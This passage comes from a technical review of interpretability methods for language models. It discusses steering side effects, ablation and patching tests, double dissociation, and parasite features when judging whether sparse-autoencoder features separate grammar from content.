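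The effects were often asymmetric. In Gemma-3-4B, steering towards thoroughness made the model disclose more uncertainty, but steering towards disclosing uncertainty made it less thorough. Among pairs with significant effects in both directions, 18–26% had opposite signs. The first-order rule allows this because it uses the steering direction of one behaviour and the readout gradient of the other. Suppose behaviours A and B have steering directions (1, 0) and (0, 1) and readout gradients (1, −0.5) and (0.5, 1). Steering towards A raises B by 0.5, while steering towards B lowers A by 0.5.

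The cosine similarity between two steering directions is the same in both orders, so it cannot correctly predict a pair whose side effects differ by order. It explained at most 19% of the variance in the side effects, and the best of several variants explained 23%.

### Forecasting from unsteered text

To forecast side effects without steering, Ong and colleagues used up to about 2,000 ordinary answers per model. From these they learned a linear map $W$, which predicts a later layer's activations from those at the steering layer, and a linear probe $r_j$ for each behaviour. The forecast is

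$$\hat{M}_{ij} = (W v_i) \cdot r_j$$

where $v_i$ is the steering direction. This is the first-order rule with $W^{\top} r_j$ as the gradient, held fixed for all prompts.

For behaviours whose effects the researchers had held out, the rank correlation between forecast and measured effects was 0.35–0.39, compared with 0.14–0.28 for cosine similarity. Among the top tenth of predicted effects, the forecast got the sign right 68–78% of the time, compared with 50–58% for always guessing the more common sign. The forecast was less useful for predicting the size of an effect, which depended mostly on how easily the target behaviour changes in general. As in Duan's study, the method worked in every model, but the researchers fitted it to each model separately.

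Most of the error came from the probes. Even when Ong and colleagues steered the model and applied the probes to the actual change in activations, the probe scores had a correlation of only 0.33–0.45 with the effects judged from the text. Noise in the measured effects can't account for much of this, because a perfect forecast would still have a correlation of at least 0.83 with them. A probe that works on ordinary text can therefore be poor at predicting how steering changes the output. This is further reason to doubt the probe scores in the experiments with voice, tense, sentiment and domain.

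None of the 67 behaviours is a grammatical property such as tense or agreement, but the same design would work for SAE features, with grammatical and content readouts as the columns. Ong and colleagues generated 1,920 answers for each steered behaviour, and at that rate 300 features would need 576,000. Measuring logit differences takes only one forward pass per prompt and steering strength, so a researcher could use them to screen all the features and generate text only for those that appear selective.

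## What a joint effect allows a study to claim

Suppose that ablating a small set of features changes both the choice between "are" and "is" and the topic of the text, each by more than matched random features do. The researcher might want to make any of four claims about the set or the model, and the joint effect bears differently on each:

| Claim | Evidence it needs | After a joint effect |
|---|---|---|
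| The set contributes to grammar | Ablating it changes the grammatical readout more than ablating matched random features | Stands |
| The set is necessary for grammar | The model gets the grammar wrong without it | Open |
| The set carries grammar and not content | Its effect on content stays within a tolerance fixed in advance, in varied contexts | False for this set |
| The model handles grammar and content separately | Several sets with opposite effects, and evidence that the model relies on them in ordinary text | Open |

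A weaker version of the third claim can still hold. If the topic changed only because the verb did, the set of features may represent only grammatical number, even though its effects extend to content. The researcher then has to show that the effect on the topic came through the verb.

*Position* sorts interpretability claims using a scheme from the computer scientist Judea Pearl, which has three levels: association, intervention and counterfactuals. If a feature's activations correlate with plural nouns, a researcher can say that grammatical number is readable from that layer. If ablating the feature changes the verb, the researcher can say that this edit affects the verb on the tested prompts. A counterfactual claim is about a single case, for example that the model would have written "is" after "The teachers" in a particular prompt if the feature had been absent. Evidence at one level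 does not support a claim at the next. In a pilot study of 186 claims from 50 interpretability papers, about half could be read as stronger than their evidence, often because of ambiguous verbs such as "encodes".

*Position* treats necessity as a counterfactual claim. Anyone can rerun a network on the same prompt without the feature, but it is hard to decide what else to hold fixed. Later layers may compensate for the loss by using information they don't normally use, so that the model still produces the right verb even though it usually relies on the feature.

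### A contribution that is not necessary

*From Correlation to Cause* (Munigety, 2026) gives an example of features that contribute to an output without being necessary for it. GPT-2 small had to complete sentences such as "When Mary and Tom went to the store, Tom gave a book to". The readout was the logit of the correct name, "Mary", minus the logit of the repeated name, "Tom", and averaged about 3.7. Munigety trained an SAE with 1,024 features on layer 9 at the last token. For each of the 16 names in the prompts, the SAE had a feature that was strongly active when that name was the answer and weakly active or inactive when it was the repeated name.

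Ablating one of the ten most selective features lowered the readout by an average of 0.67 logits on prompts whose answer was that feature's name, and barely changed it on other prompts. Yet when Munigety ablated fifteen such features together, the model still preferred the correct name on 98.4% of prompts. Munigety concluded that the features have a real but partial effect, because the model has other pathways to the answer.

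The ablations support the claim that the features contribute, but they are a weak test of redundancy. The ten features belong to ten different names, so ablating all ten removes only about one relevant feature from each prompt. If the 16 names are equally common, we'd expect the average readout to fall by 10/16 × 0.67, or about 0.42, which is close to the observed 0.39. A stronger test would ablate several features that support the same name. An average prompt has 87 active features, so there should be plenty of candidates.

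The selectivity is also limited in kind. Ablating a feature does nothing where the feature is inactive, so the lack of effect on other prompts follows largely from where the feature is active. To find out whether the "Mary" feature carries only the name, a researcher would need to measure a second output on the "Mary" prompts, such as whether the model predicts a name at all.

Even the features' contribution depended on the prompts' wording. When Munigety changed the prompts to the form "After Mary and Tom arrived at the store, it was Tom who handed a book to", the average effect of ablating the features fell to 0.42 logits, from 0.89 for the original wording in the same comparison. The features were nearly as active with the new wording.

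### Five routes to a joint effect

A joint effect doesn't show how the edit reached the two readouts. There are at least five possible routes:

| Route | Example | Result that would point to it |
|---|---|---|
| Grammar, then content | A singular verb leads the model to a new topic | The effect on content disappears when the researcher restores the number information |
| Content, then grammar | A new topic suggests a singular subject | The effect on grammar disappears when the researcher restores the topic information |
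| Common source | The model uses one representation of past tense for the verb form and for the time of the event | Both effects survive these restorations and recur with other dictionaries |
| Merged feature | The SAE has combined "plural" with "school" | Both effects survive the restorations, but another dictionary separates them |
| General damage | The edit makes the text degenerate | Unrelated readouts change too, and the effects grow faster than the edit |

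The simplest test for the route through grammar is to fix the verb. In the teachers example, the researcher writes "are" or "is" into the text, with and without the ablation, and lets the model continue. These topic scores are invented, with higher scores for text about schools:

| | After "are" | After "is" |
|---|---|---|
| Unmodified model | 10 | 9 |
| Feature ablated | 3 | 2 |

The ablation lowers the score by 7 whichever verb is in the text, while changing the verb makes a difference of only 1, so the verb did not cause the change in topic. If the scores had been 10 and 3 in both rows, the verb would explain the whole change.

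The verb may not be the only way that number reaches content, because the model can also use number internally. To test this, the researcher records the activations that carry number to the verb, ablates the feature, and patches the recorded activations back in. Let $T$ be the change in the content readout from the ablation alone and $D$ the change that remains after patching. The share that passes through the number pathway is

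$$1 - \frac{D}{T}$$

With $T = -0.8$ and $D = -0.1$, the share is 88%. Repeating the procedure with the topic pathway tests the opposite direction. For Pythia-70M, the attention head and verb feature that Solinsky and Pakhomov traced would be a natural place to patch. But Solinsky and Pakhomov also found a second route for number, and patching only one would make the share look too small. If the patched activations also carry topic information, the share will look too large. Patching a similar number of unrelated activations would be a useful control.

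Varying the strength of the edit, or dose, helps to detect general damage. Ablating the earlier feature moved grammar by −4 and content by 0.5, and the effect on content came entirely from curvature. Halving the edit halves the effect on grammar to −2 but cuts the effect on content to a quarter, about 0.13. If the first-order rule explained the joint effect, both effects would halve. Raising the activation by the same amount as the ablation lowered it also helps. Grammar then moves by +4, while content again moves by +0.5. Half the difference between the two results is 4 for grammar and 0 for content, so the feature had no first-order effect on content.

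Varying the dose can also help test whether the verb affects the topic of the generated text. If the topic shifts abruptly at the dose where "are" becomes "is", the verb probably caused the shift.

Patching can't distinguish a common source from a merged feature, because in both cases the edit reaches each readout directly. Repeating the experiment with another dictionary helps. Hedging and absorption depend on the dictionary's size and sparsity, so a merged feature may split into separate features in an SAE of a different size or type, while a common source should produce a joint effect in every dictionary. However, SAEs trained on similar text can merge features in the same way, so a joint effect in both dictionaries is weaker evidence of a common source than a difference between them is of a merged feature.

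Texts in which form and meaning vary independently provide a further test. "Scissors" is plural in form but can refer to one object. If a feature represents only plural form, ablating it after "The scissors" should change the verb but not the answer to "How many objects are there?" If the SAE has merged plurality with schools, ablating the feature should make school-related text less likely even when a plural noun appears in a text about something else. Without such texts, it may be impossible to tell whether a feature represents one property or several. *Position* gives the example of sentiment and topic, which a sparse shift autoencoder cannot recover as separate features if they always change together in the data.

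### Double dissociation

To support the claim that a model handles grammar and content separately, a study needs more than one set of features. Neuropsychologists face a similar problem when they infer how the brain is organised from the effects of injuries. In the nineteenth century, Paul Broca described patients who could no longer speak but still understood language. These patients alone would not show that speech and comprehension are separate, because speaking might be harder than understanding, so that any damage would affect it first. Carl Wernicke's patients spoke fluently, though in a jumbled way, but did not understand language. Such a pair of opposite impairments is called a double dissociation.

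The garden-path experiments provide at most half of this pattern for SAE features, since ablating features that affect next-word predictions mostly left the answers to comprehension questions unchanged.

Saha, Bergen and Khosla (2026), in *Neural networks are more modular than single neurons suggest*, used double dissociation as their criterion for separate processing. They learned a linear transformation that divides a network's activations into one subspace for each of two functions and a remainder. In a recurrent network trained on 11 cognitive tasks, they ablated each subspace and measured performance on two tasks: responding in the direction opposite a stimulus, and choosing the stronger of two stimuli. Groups of single neurons scored 0.00 for double dissociation, subspaces found by rotation scored 0.37, and subspaces found by a more flexible linear map scored 0.47. Two functions can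 therefore be separable even if no neuron is specialised for either.

The study also reports a dissociation between syntax and semantics in language models, based on a different kind of evidence. The researchers trained one subspace to place sentences with the same grammatical template close together and another to do the same for paraphrases. They then tested whether a sentence's nearest neighbours shared its template in the first subspace and were paraphrases of it in the second. They did not ablate either subspace in a language model, so the result shows that syntactic and semantic information can be read separately, but not whether the model uses it separately.

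Even a double dissociation from ablation would not show that grammar and content have separate mechanisms. In *Double dissociation without modularity*, Plaut (1995) produced a double dissociation between concrete and abstract words in a network that had no separate module for either. *Commentary on Thomas* explains that concrete words had more semantic features and so made better use of the network's recurrent connections, while abstract words depended more on its feed-forward connections. Damaging the feed-forward connections impaired abstract words more, and damaging the recurrent connections impaired concrete words more, although the network used both kinds of connection for both kinds of word. Two sets of SAE features could likewise dissociate because grammar and content rely on the same mechanisms to different degrees.

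Chance can also produce a double dissociation. In *Why Double Dissociations Don't Mean Much* (2000), Juola and Plunkett found apparent double dissociations in a network with a single mechanism and attributed them to the tails of a bell curve. The risk is high when a researcher searches a large dictionary. Suppose that 1,000 features all move both readouts by 0.5, and that each measurement has a standard error of 0.2. About 11 features will show an effect of at least 0.5 on grammar and less than 0.1 on content, and about 11 will show the reverse. Measuring the selected features again on new prompts would show that they move both readouts.

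Inferring separate mechanisms from separate effects can also fail. *Double Dissociation and Isolable Cognitive Processes* describes systematically damaging a simple electrical system and argues that double dissociations in a modular system typically do not reveal its modules. Nick Chater, a cognitive scientist, concludes that double dissociation is not reliable as an abstract principle and that each case needs to be judged on its merits, together with other evidence.

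Kadlec and van Rooij recommend a stronger pattern, called reversed association, in which two measures rise together in one comparison but move in opposite directions in another. Suppose that steering feature P raises the grammar readout by 2 and the content readout by 1, while steering feature Q raises grammar by 1 and content by 2. Both readouts rise from the unmodified model to Q, but grammar rises and content falls from Q to P. A single underlying quantity could not produce this pattern if each readout always rose or always fell as that quantity increased, so at least two processes must be involved.

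This is a modest conclusion in a language model, because activations have hundreds or thousands of dimensions and the pattern will appear whenever the gradients of the two readouts point in sufficiently different directions. It does not imply that separate processes handle grammar and content. But P and Q do show that two entangled features can be evidence that the readouts can be controlled separately.

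### Cancelling the effect on content

To control grammar alone, the researcher can combine P and Q so that their effects on content cancel. Doubling the edit to P and subtracting the edit to Q gives

$$2\,(2, 1) - (1, 2) = (3, 0)$$

The combined edit moves the grammar readout by 3 and leaves the content readout unchanged, while $2Q - P$ moves content by 3 and leaves grammar unchanged. In terms of the first-order rule, each of these edits is orthogonal to the gradient of the readout it leaves unchanged, even though neither $P$ nor $Q$ is orthogonal to either gradient.

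If the combined edit works, it shows that grammar can be changed without changing that content readout, at that layer and on the tested prompts. P and Q are still not grammar features, because each moves both readouts. The edit may also change other content. If P moves a second content readout, such as sentiment, by 1 and Q moves it by 0.5, the combined edit moves it by 1.5. Holding sentiment fixed as well would generally require a third feature.

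The calculation also assumes additivity, meaning that doubling the edit to P doubles its effects and that editing Q does not alter them. If the doubled edit moves content by 2.5 instead of 2, the combined edit changes content by 0.5. Effects were close to additive in only some of the earlier experiments, so the researcher has to apply the combined edit and measure its effect. This is preferably done on new prompts, because a change in either gradient could stop the effects from cancelling.

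Measurement error matters more when the two features have similar effects. If each measured effect has an independent error of 0.1, the predicted effect of $2P - Q$ on content has an error of about 0.22, which is small compared with its effect of 3 on grammar. If Q's effects were (2, 1.2) instead, cancelling the effect on content would require $1.2P - Q$, which moves grammar by only 0.4. The error on content would be about 0.16, so the data would be compatible with a side effect almost as large as the intended effect.

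### Control through a spurious pathway

An edit that controls grammar perfectly may still provide little evidence about how the model produces it. In *Parasite Features*, Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026) tested a rule that English does not have: the gender of a subject controls the number of its verb, so "The man next to the counter" leads to "is" and "The woman next to the counter" leads to "are". They trained a linear map of Pythia-1B's activations so that exchanging one coordinate between two sentences would produce this behaviour. The exchange strongly affected the verb, although the unmodified model does not follow the rule.

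The trick is to read one direction and write another. If $x_{\text{base}}$ is the activation to be edited and $x_{\text{source}}$ is the activation from the other sentence, exchanging the coordinate amounts to

$$x' = x_{\text{base}} + \big(r \cdot (x_{\text{source}} - x_{\text{base}})\big)\,w$$

where $r$ is the direction the map reads and $w$ is the direction it writes. Suppose that the first coordinate is −1 for a man and +1 for a woman, and that the model writes a plural verb only if the second coordinate is positive. Both subjects are singular, so their activations are (−1, −2) and (1, −2). With $r = (1, 0)$ and $w = (1, 2)$, inserting the woman's value into the man's sentence gives

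$$(-1, -2) + 2\,(1, 2) = (1, 2)$$

and the verb becomes plural. The model never used the first coordinate to choose the verb. The map created the connection. Sutter and colleagues call the result a parasite feature, and they prove that such maps exist whenever a direction separates the inputs clearly enough and another controls the output.

Content can be connected in the same way. In Llama-3.1-8B, Sutter and colleagues made the topic of a review control its sentiment. For example, when the model was given a positive review of a concert, inserting the value from a positive review of a breakfast was meant to make a negative verdict more likely. On new sentences, such exchanges multiplied the odds of the intended verdict over the other one by about 37. A researcher who saw only this result might conclude that the model stores topic and sentiment together.

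Ablation can help identify parasite features. For two-digit addition, Sutter and colleagues found a two-dimensional subspace that seemed to represent whether to carry a one. Exchanging values in it changed the tens digit as expected. But removing the subspace lowered the model's accuracy only from 99.1% to 98.8%, while removing random subspaces left it at 99.12% on average. The subspace could therefore control the answer without being necessary for it. This is strong evidence of a parasite feature, but not conclusive, because the model might have compensated for the loss. Sutter and colleagues also trained maps to make the same carry information change the answer by any amount from 1 to 9, and each map worked at least 96.6% of the time. Because the method so easily confirmed these absurd rules, it provides little support for the plausible one.

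Sutter and colleagues suggest, but did not test, that SAEs could have a similar problem, because a feature also reads with one vector and writes with another. Reconstruction should offer some protection, since a feature that is active on "woman" but writes plurality would worsen the reconstruction of singular sentences. The protection is weaker if the two properties often occur together in the training text, as in hedging.

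The combined edit $2P - Q$ is weaker evidence of what the model uses, because the researcher chose it for its effects. To show that the model uses this direction for agreement, the researcher should remove it from the model's activations on ordinary text and check whether agreement gets worse. The researcher should also check that singular and plural sentences differ along the direction as the edit's effects predict. Sutter and colleagues found such a match for genuine subject–verb agreement, with singular-subject sentences already lying in the region where the model writes singular verbs and plural-subject sentences in the region where it writes plural verbs.

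### A fault in the dictionary or a fact about language

Entangled features could be a fault of SAEs, or they could accurately reflect language, in which form and meaning depend on each other.

The case for a fault starts from the training objective. *Position* points out that many different sparse dictionaries can reconstruct the same activations about equally well, so a good reconstruction score does not show that the features are the model's own units. The experiments on hedging and absorption show how training can merge concepts that have separate directions. The results of Saha and colleagues also suggest that the choice of axes matters, since information that looks mixed along one set of axes can be largely separate along another. They scored how much better each subspace was than the other at finding its own type of sentence, on a scale where 0 means no advantage. The scores were 0.33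 for syntax and 0.16 for semantics when they could only sort single neurons into groups, and rose to 0.85 and 0.67 when they could rotate the axes.

Some grammatical forms, such as past-tense endings and German articles, carry meaning, so no dictionary should have a feature that changes them without affecting meaning. The supervised methods in RAVEL also failed to separate some attributes, even though they were trained to do so. Saha and colleagues similarly note that extensive neuroscience studies have not found a reliable separation of syntax and semantics in the human language network. But those studies compared small volumes of brain tissue, so they could have missed a separation at another level, and findings about the brain are only indirect evidence about language models.

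A third possibility is that the model itself connects properties that are separate in language. For example, a model may represent the passive partly as a sign of science because scientific writing uses it so often. An SAE that reproduced this connection would describe the model correctly, even though the passive does not mean "science". This could explain some of the side effects that Mueller and colleagues found. They trained their SAEs on sentences with nearly independent labels, but the language models had learned from ordinary text.

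Much of the dispute therefore depends on how the study measures content. The plural's double role can explain a change in how many teachers the text describes, but a change of topic probably comes from the SAE, the model's learned associations or damage from the edit. A supervised search for directions at the same layer could narrow down these explanations. If it finds a direction that changes the verb without changing the topic, and removing that direction from ordinary text impairs agreement, the SAE has probably merged information that the model represents separately. If repeated searches with different methods fail, the entanglement is more likely to be in the model.
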